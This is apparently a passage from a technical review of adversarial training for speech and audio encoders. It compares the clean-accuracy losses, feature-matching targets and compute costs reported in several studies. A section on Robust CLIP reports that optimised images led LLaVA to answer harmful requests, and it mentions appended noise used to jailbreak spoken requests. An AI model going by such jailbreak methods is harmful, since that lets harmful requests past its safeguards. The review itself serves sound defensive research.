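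Accuracy under attack gives the hypothesis some further support. The fully fine-tuned encoder kept 91% of its clean accuracy for keywords under attack, but only 65% for speakers and 62% for emotions. A faint perturbation can apparently override the cues for speakers and emotions more easily than those for keywords. But a classifier choosing among more than a thousand speakers will also have many similar voices to confuse, whatever cues it uses.

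These figures may understate what a transcription model would lose. Fine-tuning for speaker identification used the speakers' names as labels, which trained the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes one voice from another. Adversarial training on transcripts gives the encoder no incentive to keep that information.

### Faint sounds and frozen encoders

If an encoder relies on faint cues for a task, quiet noise that masks those cues should harm that task first. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) measured how added noise affects eight frozen encoders, including Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v2. They trained classifiers on clean audio, then added white noise or recorded sounds such as church bells, insects and a hand saw.

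Of the four tasks, emotion recognition was the most sensitive to sound added near the level of the background noise already in the recordings. At IEMOCAP's background level, the most damaging recorded sound lowered emotion accuracy by 9 to 13 points on every encoder. Intent recognition, speaker verification and transcription lost less near the background levels of their own datasets, but those levels differ, so the tasks weren't compared at equal loudness. At an SNR of 40 dB or higher, the average loss was below one point on all four tasks.

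Kovalev and Manocha also moved the same sounds between the speech and the pauses. At 20 dB, sounds that were active most of the time raised WER by 5.6 points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses. Position mattered much less for emotion recognition, where overlapping sounds did more damage in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Emotion classifiers may therefore use some information from the pauses, such as breaths or sighs. If so, adversarial training could easily remove it, because a perturbation that is faint relative to the speech can be louder than anything else in a pause.

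A robust encoder would probably still recognise a terrified voice but might miss mild irritation. In recordings of actors repeating the same sentence, the largest change of emotion or intensity moved an encoder's features 6.5 to 8.2 times as far as the most consistent repetitions did, and that change always involved strongly fearful speech. Accuracy figures usually average over all emotions and intensities, so they wouldn't show the difference between strong and mild emotions.

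This experiment doesn't involve adversarial training. It also can't show whether a classifier trained on clean audio fails because an insect's buzz masks a cue or because its training data had no buzzing.

### Speaker identification

*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell 251 LibriSpeech readers apart, using 90% of each reader's recordings for training and the rest for testing. A follow-up, *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020), used the same data and network design. Both studies capped the perturbation at 0.002 per audio sample, for an SNR of about 30 dB. The attack in the table is PGD, with 100 steps in the first study and 40 in the second.

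| Training | Jati and colleagues: clean | Under attack | Pal and colleagues: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| FGSM | 82% | 0% | 97.6% | 9.6% |
| PGD, ten steps | 92% | 43% | 97.3% | 75.6% |
| Smoothness penalty | 96% | 0% | – | – |
| Feature scattering | – | – | 96.1% | 53.2% |
| Hybrid | – | – | 97.7% | 78.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about two points in both studies. But the error rate rose by a third in Jati and colleagues' study, from 6% to 8%, and sixfold in Pal and colleagues' study, from 0.45% to 2.7%. The sixfold increase could be harder to accept in an application that identifies customers by voice.

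The results of FGSM training depend heavily on the training recipe. In Jati and colleagues' study, it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and gave no protection, even against FGSM itself. In Pal and colleagues' study, it lowered clean accuracy by only 1.9 points. Pal and colleagues made 200 passes over the data and reduced the learning rate in stages, whereas Jati and colleagues made 30 passes with a different optimiser. The 12-point drop was probably due more to poor training than to lost vocal cues.

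Lower sensitivity can even improve speaker identification. Jati and colleagues' smoothness penalty, which applies when a small change in the audio moves the network's output too far, raised clean accuracy from 94% to 96%, perhaps by reducing overfitting. However, it took 2,500 passes and didn't stop the PGD attack. Pal and colleagues' hybrid method computes perturbations that simultaneously raise the classification loss, move the output away from its clean value and favour the most likely wrong speaker. It did slightly better than PGD training both on clean recordings and under attack.

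White noise was not an effective substitute for either defense. Jati and colleagues added it to the training recordings, scaled to the maximum perturbation allowed to the attacker. Clean accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, but accuracy fell from 25% to 17% under FGSM and stayed at zero under PGD.

Volunteers record LibriSpeech's audiobooks at home, often using the same microphone in the same room for every recording, so a network can identify a reader partly by the hiss of the recording. Adversarial training would discourage reliance on such a faint clue. Some of the two-point loss may therefore be unrelated to the voice, and that part might not occur in a service that records its users through many different microphones.

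### Effect of the perturbation budget

Joshi and colleagues (2021) varied the training budget over a much wider range in a study of 40 LibriSpeech readers. They started from a network pretrained on more than 6,000 speakers and tested it on 1,283 recordings. The last two columns give the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks under iterative white-box attack at two caps.

| Training budget (ε) | Clean, PGD training | Clean, FGSM training | PGD training, attack at 0.001 | PGD training, attack at 0.01 |
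|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 97.5% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 71.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% |
| Random, up to 0.01 | 75.5% | 89.1% | 72.7% | 39.4% |
| 0.1 | Did not converge | 46.4% | – | – |
| Random, up to 0.1 | – | 72.8% | – | – |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.001 is a good trade-off. It lowers accuracy on clean recordings by 2.8 points and raises accuracy under an attack of the same size from 2.3% to 90.3%. A budget of 0.01 reduces clean accuracy by 29 points, and the network identifies only 39% of speakers under an equally large attack. Joshi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy at larger budgets unacceptable.

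The larger budgets are also very loud. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, a perturbation that stays at a cap of 0.001 throughout gives an SNR of 34 dB, and one at 0.01 gives 14 dB. At 0.1, the perturbation has four times the power of the speech. Most attackers want their perturbation to go unnoticed, so the drop to 71% is little guide to how much accuracy a realistic defence would lose. With budgets of about 28 to 34 dB, PGD training lowered accuracy by between 2.0 and 2.8 points in all three LibriSpeech studies.

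The steep fall in accuracy is consistent with the lost-cue hypothesis, but part of it comes from what Pal and colleagues call label leaking. An attacker computes an FGSM perturbation from the correct speaker's name, so the perturbation contains information about who is speaking. A network that learns to rely on this information does badly on clean recordings, which lack it, whether or not it could have used the voice. The network trained with FGSM at 0.1 identified 46.4% of speakers on clean recordings and 96.1% on recordings with an FGSM perturbation of the same size.

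Another experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that a network needs few faint cues to tell apart 40 people reading aloud. They fine-tuned the network on recordings with random noise and added noise to each test recording. The test noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, giving it 16 times the power of speech at a level of 0.05. The network still identified the speaker 98.0% of the time. Random noise partly averages out over several seconds, so a faint cue could have survived if it lasted throughout the recording, but not if it lasted only a moment.

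The same noise protected much better than PGD training. Under an iterative attack at 0.01, a network trained with noise was 97.7% accurate when noise was also added at test time and 0.5% accurate when it wasn't. An attacker who averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise would probably do more damage. Even so, the 29-point loss under PGD training at this budget looks more like a failure of training than a limit inherent in recognizing speakers by voice.

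### Emotion recognition

Adversarial training sometimes improves emotion recognition. *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models* (Ren, Baird and colleagues, 2020) used DEMoS, a set of 9,365 short Italian recordings in which 68 speakers express seven emotions. The test speakers didn't appear in the training data. The paper reports unweighted average recall, which is the share of each emotion's recordings classified correctly, averaged so that rare emotions count as much as common ones.

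Training three convolutional networks on equal parts clean and FGSM-perturbed spectrograms, at each of five perturbation sizes, raised recall on the clean test set in all 15 cases, by 2.9 points on average. The network that did best on the development set improved from 83.6% to 86.7% on the test set. Adding random noise to the same training data gave 83.3%, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations and not just from the extra examples.

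A variant of the method adds a feature-matching penalty on the distance between the network's features for the clean and perturbed versions of a recording. This reversed the result, and clean recall fell in 13 of 15 cases, with a median change of −1.5 points and one drop of 18 points. Ren and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the penalty's effect on the features of the clean recordings. But the penalty usually brought recall under attack closer to recall on clean recordings.

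*Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chang, Laridi and colleagues, 2022) also reports gains on DEMoS. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the network and shares only the weights. Clean recall was 94.1% with ordinary training, 96.0% with FGSM training and 95.4% with five-step PGD training. With these gains, roughly 25 to 36 more of the 1,874 test recordings were classified correctly. The same speakers appear in the training and test data, so the figures don't show how well the network would do with a new voice.

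Adversarial training raised recall from 21% to 90% under FGSM attacks and from 10% to 87% under PGD attacks. It did not help against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Recall under that attack was 3% without adversarial training and 2% with it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and Qadir, 2018), an earlier and often-cited paper, doesn't show how its defence affects clean accuracy. Before any defence, the network correctly separated positive from negative emotions in 68.4% of cases on one dataset and 56.4% on another. After the defence, the paper reports only the error rate under attack. Its "adversarial" examples also contain ordinary recordings of a café, a meeting and a station, which were scaled to be hard to notice but not optimised against the network, so training on them is noise augmentation.

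The gains on DEMoS and the loss of 4.9 points on IEMOCAP with wav2vec 2.0 come from very different experiments. DEMoS contains less than eight hours of speech, so the networks trained on it had much to gain from extra examples, whereas wav2vec 2.0 had already learned from a large amount of audio. The DEMoS perturbations also changed logarithmic spectrograms, so they were less likely than waveform perturbations to drown out quiet sounds. The IEMOCAP result is the better guide for a developer who wants to protect a large pretrained encoder against doctored recordings.

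### Environmental sounds

Adversarial training reduces accuracy most in classifiers of environmental sounds. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) fine-tuned six image-recognition networks on images made from audio in two datasets. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, and UrbanSound8K has 8,732 shorter clips in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and dog barks. With ordinary training, the networks were 64% to 72% accurate on ESC-50 and 86% to 91% accurate on UrbanSound8K.

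They used Fourier and wavelet spectrogram images, which divide time and frequency differently. They also tried each with tonnetz features, which describe harmony. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy after FGSM training, apparently in percentage points.

| Dataset and input | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-56 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, Fourier | 6.9 | 10.9 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
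| ESC-50, wavelet | 8.4 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| ESC-50, Fourier + tonnetz | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| ESC-50, wavelet + tonnetz | 19.1 | 18.5 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier | 10.4 | 21.4 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 23.1 | 14.7 |
| UrbanSound8K, wavelet | 16.4 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier + tonnetz | 25.8 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 26.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
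| UrbanSound8K, wavelet + tonnetz | 16.8 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 24.6 |

The average drop was 18 points. It varied little between networks, from 16 points for GoogLeNet to 20 for ResNet-34, but depended strongly on the input. The networks lost an average of 22 points with tonnetz features and 14 without.

Before adversarial training, adding tonnetz features to the Fourier spectrograms of ESC-50 raised average accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.2%. After adversarial training, networks with these features averaged 45%, while those without them averaged 57%. A network that gave the tonnetz features no weight could have stayed near 57%, so at least 12 points of the loss were avoidable.

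The training method may explain much of the remaining difference. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues appear to have given all the weight in the loss to perturbed examples, whereas Ren and colleagues weighted clean and perturbed examples equally and gained accuracy with the same one-step attack. Their perturbation sizes aren't comparable either. These differences make it rash to conclude that sirens and barks are inherently harder to protect than emotions.

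The protection was modest given such large drawbacks. When the size of the perturbation was limited, attacks still fooled the robust networks about half the time. Without the limit, they succeeded more than 90% of the time, but needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before.

*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) reports that more accurate sound classifiers are, on average, easier to fool. It compares ordinary classifiers with different inputs, so it doesn't measure what any of them would lose by becoming robust.

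### Missing measurements

All the sound-event results come from image networks of a kind developers no longer use for audio-language models. *Hierarchical Stabilization*, the one test on large pretrained encoders, has no sound-event task. None of these studies applies adversarial training to Whisper and then measures speaker, emotion or sound-event recognition.

The sound datasets also don't test the hardest case, a quiet event behind louder sound. In ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, the event is usually the main sound in the clip, so it is far louder than the perturbation. An assistant listening to a conversation may have to notice a smoke alarm in another room, 20 dB below the speech. That is beyond the 16 dB limit for a 22 dB budget, so an encoder that fully resisted such perturbations could not reliably report the alarm, even if it did well on ESC-50.

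A test of a complete audio-language model could also miss the damage, because the language model may leave much of the encoder's information about sounds unused, as Jo and colleagues' probes showed. The loss would then appear only when a developer connected the encoder to a language model that used more of that information.

The most relevant missing experiment would start with an encoder hardened against transcription attacks. Such an encoder could lose more than the 5.5 and 4.9 points that wav2vec 2.0 lost when trained on speaker and emotion labels.

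## How the training target decides what is lost

When an encoder is adversarially trained to produce correct transcripts, its features can stop distinguishing a cheerful "fine" from a bitter one without increasing the loss. A developer can instead train the encoder to match the original encoder's features for the clean recording. It then has to preserve whatever those features contain, which may include tone of voice and background sounds.

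### What a transcript target leaves out

Adversarial training on transcripts can distort tone indirectly, because the same weights help to compute the features for words and for tone. An update that stabilises the words can therefore distort the tone, and the transcription loss won't correct it. The training doesn't remove tone directly, because it penalises the gradient of that loss, and any part of the features that the decoder ignores adds nothing to the gradient.

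Training can cause this kind of damage even without perturbations. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes an audio model that was trained further on spoken words, read speech and audiobooks. Its keyword-spotting score rose from 13% to 89%, while its emotion-recognition score fell from 35% to 21%.

A transcript target doesn't always have this effect, however. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, tested whether a transcription encoder keeps prosody, meaning pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses. They trained a detector to recognise the end of a speaker's turn, with and without 41 hand-built measurements of prosody, and scored it by the chance that it ranks a true turn end above another moment. The measurements raised the score by 0.092, from 0.685, when the detector used the raw spectrogram, but by only 0.006, from 0.893,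 when it used the encoder's final features. The encoder apparently already supplied most of what the measurements could add. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 showed the same pattern.

Cues to the end of a turn may survive training for transcription because they also help with that task, for example by marking where a phrase stops. Cues to sarcasm or mild irritation might be lost. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) treats transcription models' emphasis on words as the main obstacle to building a prosody-aware encoder from Whisper. It adds a network that must reconstruct the original spectrogram from the transcript and a set of prosody features, so those features have to include the tone.

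### Matching the original encoder's features

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced the feature-matching method for image encoders that sit inside larger models. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original, the loss for an input *x* is

$$L(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{0}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

For each input, a frozen copy of the encoder computes the clean features. PGD then searches for the perturbation that moves the features of the encoder being trained furthest from the clean ones, and training updates that encoder's weights to reduce the distance. The method needs no transcripts or labels, so a speech developer could use any recording.

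A low loss guarantees both robustness and clean performance. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so the features of the clean input are also at most √*L* from the originals. Suppose a linear emotion classifier has a weight vector of length 1 and the loss is 4. Its score can then change by at most 2, so any recording it classified correctly by a margin of more than 2 stays correct, with or without an attack. The guarantee holds only for inputs whose true loss is low, and a low PGD estimate of the loss is not enough to establish that.

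Feature matching doesn't remove the limit on faint sounds. If an attacker can make recordings with and without a quiet engine identical, the encoder has to give both altered recordings the same features. If the original features are a distance *D* apart, the average loss on the pair is at least *D*²/4 for any encoder. Training can reduce the worst-case distance by moving the two sets of features towards each other, but this weakens the trace of the engine.

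The squared distance also gives little weight to information that accounts for little of the variation in the features. If emotion accounts for 1% of that variation, erasing it completely would add only that 1% to the encoder's loss, even though a classifier may depend on it.

The choice of layers to match also affects what is lost. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that found Whisper's intermediate layers capture non-speech sounds, so matching only the final layer wouldn't directly protect a system that uses those layers. In *Hierarchical Stabilization*, stabilising every layer also gave better results than stabilising only the last one.

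### Results with image encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues tested feature matching on CLIP, an encoder that places images and their descriptions in a shared feature space. LLaVA, a vision-language model, uses CLIP much as an audio-language model uses Whisper. The researchers compared feature matching with an earlier method that adversarially trains CLIP to pick the right class name for ImageNet photographs. Both methods used the same photographs and ten PGD steps, and neither retrained LLaVA's language model.

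The LLaVA figures average its scores on two captioning and two question-answering tests. The last two columns give CLIP's own clean accuracy.

| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | ImageNet | 13 other image sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 2.3 | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained on class names | 61.6 | 28.3 | 80.2% | 60.0% |
| Matched to original features | 71.1 | 33.2 | 74.2% | 67.0% |

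Training on class names raised accuracy on ImageNet by five points but lowered it by 13 points on the other image sets. On photographs of car models, accuracy fell from 78% to 50% after class-name training and to 71% after feature matching. LLaVA lost 14.6 points with the class-name encoder and 5.1 with the feature-matched encoder, which was also more robust.

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the larger drop in performance to two properties of the class-name loss. It uses only ImageNet's categories, so training can distort the features that separate other things. It also depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily, although LLaVA uses both direction and length. A transcript loss has a similar weakness, because Whisper's decoder can adapt to changed features during training, while a language model attached to the old encoder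 can't.

Feature matching failed on satellite images. Accuracy on one set fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly below the class-name encoder's 26.1%. ImageNet contains mostly everyday photographs, so training on it may have done little to preserve features for views from above. By analogy, a developer who matches Whisper's features only on read speech might still lose the features for sirens and barking dogs. Recordings of these sounds would be easy to add to the training data because they need no labels.

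Both robust encoders also resisted image jailbreaks. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, together with an image optimised to make it comply. LLaVA gave 24 harmful answers with the original encoder, 14 with the class-name encoder and 15 with the matched one. Without the optimised changes to the image, the counts were 12, 14 and 13, so the robust encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect. When the changes were allowed to be four times as large, LLaVA gave 23 harmful answers with each robust encoder and 36 with the original. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary because a better attack might succeed more often.

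This suggests that an encoder can block some jailbreaks without being trained on refusals. But the result may not carry over to the three seconds of noise that Huang and colleagues appended to spoken requests. That noise adds new audio rather than slightly changing the existing audio, so a limit on the change to each sample doesn't cover it.

Feature matching reduces the loss of clean performance but doesn't eliminate it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a later study that makes CLIP's text encoder robust as well, still reports some loss of clean accuracy.

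### Feature matching in speech recognisers

TransferBreaker adds feature matching to a transcript loss instead of replacing it. Nafez and colleagues penalise the average squared difference between the fine-tuned model's features for the perturbed recording and the public model's features for the clean one:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{d}\left\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here *h*ₜ gives the features of the model being trained, *h*_b gives those of the frozen public model, and *d* is the number of values compared. The difference inside the norm is the sum of the shift that the perturbation causes in the model being trained and that model's drift from the public model on clean speech.

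To separate these, Nafez and colleagues also tried matching the model's own current clean features, which penalises only the shift. They held the clean features fixed during each update because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by giving every recording the same features. The same problem may help explain why Ren and colleagues' feature penalty, which compared two outputs of one network, lowered clean emotion recall.

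The table gives clean WER followed by WER under transferred attack. The rest of TransferBreaker is the same in all three columns.

| Model and language | No matching | Own clean features | Frozen original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Polish | 12.8% / 28.4% | 12.5% / 26.6% | 12.0% / 24.2% |
| Whisper-medium, Portuguese | 15.9% / 26.0% | 15.5% / 24.0% | 15.1% / 21.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Polish | 16.4% / 26.5% | 16.6% / 25.9% | 16.8% / 24.8% |
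| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 23.3% / 34.5% | 23.6% / 33.8% | 23.9% / 32.7% |

Matching the frozen original gave the lowest WER under attack in every case. On clean speech, it lowered WER for Whisper and raised it slightly for wav2vec 2.0. In Arabic, WER fell by 0.8 points for Whisper and rose by 0.4 for wav2vec 2.0. WER for MMS-1B changed by at most 0.2 points in any language. Averaged over all nine combinations, matching left clean WER almost unchanged and lowered WER under attack by three points.

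The models' designs may explain the difference. Whisper has a large decoder that can learn Polish spelling and vocabulary while the encoder stays close to its original state. In wav2vec 2.0, only a linear layer follows the encoder, so the encoder itself has to change to improve the transcripts, and the penalty on drift limits that change. MMS-1B also has no text decoder but lost almost nothing, so design can't fully explain the difference.

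Whisper's improvement also depends on which perturbations are used in training. When they came only from the public model, matching lowered Whisper's clean WER by 0.2 points in Polish and not at all in Portuguese. Matching may therefore be repairing damage done by the mixed perturbations that TransferBreaker normally uses.

A stronger penalty can make clean transcription less accurate. Polish Whisper had a clean WER of 12.4% with a weight of 1, 12.0% with the default of 2.5, and 12.7% with a weight of 5. Raising the weight above the default hardly improved WER under attack. For wav2vec 2.0, clean WER rose steadily with the weight, from 16.5% to 17.0%.

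Making features much more stable may reduce errors only slightly. Nafez and colleagues' linear estimate is that matching reduced the features' typical movement under perturbation by about 42% for Polish Whisper and 68% for Polish wav2vec 2.0. Yet WER under attack fell by 4.2 points for Whisper and only 1.7 for wav2vec 2.0. Some of the movement that matching removes is probably largely unrelated to the words.

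Nafez and colleagues measured only word and character errors. The main advantage of a feature target over a transcript should be that it preserves information besides the words, which their experiments can't detect.

### A robust speech tokenizer

ROSETok is a speech tokenizer, a network that converts speech into a sequence of discrete codes and can turn the codes back into sound. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, trained it to reconstruct the clean recording from a noisy one. A second loss trained its encoder to produce features that point in the same direction as those of a frozen Whisper-large-v3.

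The first stage of ROSETok's training used about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise. The second stage, called attack-aware fine-tuning, used 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings perturbed to disrupt the features of several speech encoders. From these perturbed recordings, ROSETok learned to produce the clean sound and Whisper's features for the clean recordings.

They tested the features by passing them to a language model with 135 million parameters, which they trained on clean recordings to identify the intent of a spoken command. They also measured how intelligible the reconstructed speech was on a scale from 0 to 1.

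| Measure | Tuning | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent score | Before | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| Intent score | After | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |
| Reconstruction | Before | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.842 |
| Reconstruction | After | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.903 |

The intent score fell by 0.3 points on clean speech but by 3.6 under random noise, where errors rose by about half. The second stage replaced random noise with attack perturbations, so the network may have lost some of its ability to handle the noise. Using both in the second stage might avoid this. If a service receives otherwise clean speech, the tuning reduces total errors once attackers alter more than about 2% of recordings. With speech as noisy as in the test, the threshold is about 19%.

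Resistance to random noise is again a poor guide to resistance to attacks. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tokenizer with five parallel branches that vote on each bit of the code. During training, a minority of the branches receive a noisy recording, and a consensus loss pulls all five towards their average. In Zhang and colleagues' test, StableToken's features before this vote scored 96.7 on clean speech and 95.4 under random noise, both higher than ROSETok's scores, but only 35.0 under attack.

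In a smaller ROSETok experiment that used a simple classifier instead of a language model, removing the Whisper target lowered the intent score on clean speech from 61.1 to 7.1. Reconstruction barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.947. The features still contained the sound of the command, but not in a form the classifier could use to work out its meaning.

The choice of teacher, the model that supplies the target features, mattered almost as much. The classifier scored 73.9 with Whisper as the teacher and 31.5 with HuBERT, while reconstruction was again equal. Whisper learned from transcripts, so it's a natural choice for a task that depends on words. The ranking could differ for recognizing speakers or emotions, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

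A developer could also combine several teachers. *Learning Speech Attribute Representations via Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026) trains one encoder to match separate models of meaning, speaker, language and emotion. The encoder performs competitively with encoders trained for a single attribute. Such a target would give emotion its own term in the loss, so losing information about emotion would increase the loss. However, no one has combined this method with worst-case perturbations.

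ROSETok's results are weaker evidence about adversarial training than they appear. Zhang and colleagues generated the 2,000 perturbed recordings in advance and didn't recompute them during training. They tested ROSETok against the same attack they used in training, and the paper reports no white-box attack on the tokenizer. In Nafez and colleagues' experiments, training on a fixed model's perturbations protected much less well against other attacks. Zhang and colleagues say that ROSETok isn't a complete defence.

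Spoken commands are also a narrow test. "Turn on the kitchen lights" has the same intent in an angry voice or with a dog barking, so an encoder could discard information about emotion and background sounds and still achieve a perfect score.

### Wider tests inside audio-language models

Some defences of complete audio-language models have been tested on emotion, environmental sound and music, but not against optimised waveform perturbations. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) froze three such models and trained only eight vectors, inserted between the audio features and the question. The training target was the model's own answer to the clean recording. The disturbances were random noise, silenced stretches, a voice speaking a wrong answer, and misleading text.

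Clean accuracy rose in six of nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell by at most 1.2 points in the others. With recordings at 10 and 0 dB, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on a benchmark of speech, sound and music rose from 67.2% to 74.7%. Some of the clean gains come from models answering more often. Qwen2.5-Omni declined 16% of the clean questions on one benchmark before training and none after, while its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.1%.

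*EchoDistill* (2026) also trains a model on noisy audio to match its behaviour on clean audio. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 62.9% on noisy audio and from 76.6% to 77.6% on clean audio. The comparison methods also trained on noisy audio, so the clean target probably contributed to the gain.

These results make it plausible that a model's own behaviour on clean inputs is a good target for preserving general audio understanding, but they don't measure what a robust encoder would lose. Mousavi and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged. Its features therefore keep all their information about emotion and background sounds, but an optimised perturbation can move them as far as before.

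The audio counterpart of the LLaVA experiment would replace Whisper in an audio-language model with a feature-matched version, without retraining the language model. Mousavi and colleagues' benchmarks could measure the loss on emotion, sound and music separately. Comparing these results with those of a second version trained on transcripts would show how much of the loss comes from the training target.

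## How much more compute robust training needs

Adversarial training is slow because the network must run many times to find the perturbations for each weight update. With ten PGD steps, it takes about seven to nine times as much computing time as ordinary training. The finished model has the same layers and number of weights as an ordinary one, so it transcribes a recording just as fast. A filter in front of the recogniser would add work to every request.

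### Counting passes through the network

An ordinary training step has three parts, which take roughly equal amounts of arithmetic:

- The forward pass computes the network's output and the loss.
- The input-gradient pass carries the gradient of the loss back through the layers, as far as the audio if necessary.
- The weight-gradient pass works out how each weight should change.

If each part counts as one unit, an ordinary step costs 3. A PGD step changes the audio and not the weights, so it needs only the first two parts and costs 2. Standard adversarial fine-tuning, as Nafez and colleagues run it, takes ten such steps and then updates the weights on both the clean and the perturbed recording:

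$$10 \times 2 + 3 + 3 = 26, \qquad \frac{26}{3} \approx 8.7$$

TransferBreaker needs more compute because half of its batches use gradients from two models. A perturbation computed from the public model alone takes 20 units of compute and one computed from both models takes 40, so the average is 30. The method also needs up to one more forward pass to compute the public model's features for the clean recording.

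| Training | Finding perturbations | Updating weights | Total | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step, with clean copy | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Ten-step, with clean copy | 20 | 6 | 26 | 8.7 |
| TransferBreaker | 30 | 7 | 37 | 12.3 |
| TransferBreaker, both perturbations every time | 60 | 10 | 70 | 23.3 |

A common rule of thumb gives higher figures. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training with *K* PGD steps takes *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. They count a full backward pass for every step, including the weight gradients that the search doesn't use. For seven steps without a clean copy, their rule gives 8 times as much computation as ordinary training, while the count above gives 5.7. On small photographs, their seven-step training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary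 training took 780, a ratio of 6.9.

The ratio depends partly on the code. If the developer forgets to switch off weight gradients during the search, each step takes 3 units of compute instead of 2. This raises the ten-step total from 26 to 36, or 12 times the compute of ordinary training.

### Measured times for speech

Nafez and colleagues timed three kinds of fine-tuning on about 30 hours of Polish speech. They used one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and processed four recordings at a time for Whisper-medium and eight for wav2vec 2.0.

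| Model | Fine-tuning | Hours per epoch | Relative to ordinary | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Ordinary | 0.42 | 1 | 17.2 GB |
| Whisper-medium | Standard adversarial | 2.91 | 6.9 | 18.9 GB |
| Whisper-medium | TransferBreaker | 5.20 | 12.4 | 21.7 GB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Ordinary | 0.14 | 1 | 18.1 GB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Standard adversarial | 1.00 | 7.1 | 18.4 GB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TransferBreaker | 1.80 | 12.9 | 19.3 GB |

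Fine-tuning Whisper-medium for the usual four epochs takes 1.7 hours with ordinary training, 11.6 hours with the standard defence and 20.8 hours with TransferBreaker. These times are manageable for a single model in a single language, but they make experiments slow. In a day, a team could try fourteen settings with ordinary training but only two with the standard defence.

More computing time doesn't fully explain TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning. Eight epochs of the standard method would take about 23 hours at the measured rate, slightly longer than four epochs of TransferBreaker. On Polish speech, Whisper-medium had a word error rate of 41.5% under transferred attack after the eight-epoch standard run, compared with 24.2% after TransferBreaker.

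Nafez and colleagues also tried using both kinds of perturbation on every batch instead of picking one at random. Total training time for Polish Whisper-medium rose from 20.8 to 40.5 hours, a factor of 1.95, which is close to the 1.89 expected from the pass count. WER under transferred attack fell by only 0.4 points, and clean WER rose by 0.2 points.

Memory grows far less than time because the PGD steps run one after another, so each step can reuse the memory of the previous one. Only the perturbation has to be kept between steps. TransferBreaker also has to hold the frozen public model in memory, but it needs no gradients or optimiser state for those weights. Whisper-medium has roughly 0.8 billion weights, which take up 1.6 GB at two bytes each or 3.2 GB at four. The measured increase over the standard defence is 2.8 GB, which lies between those two figures.

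### Why the count and the clock disagree

Going by the number of passes, standard adversarial fine-tuning should take 8.7 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the measured ratios are 6.9 and 7.1. One likely reason is that some work, such as loading audio and applying the weight update, happens once per batch however long the search is. If this work takes about 0.9 units per batch, the ratio for Whisper becomes 26.9/3.9, which matches the measured 6.9. That much fixed work is plausible with only four recordings in a batch, because the optimiser updates the same hundreds of millions of weights whatever the batch size.

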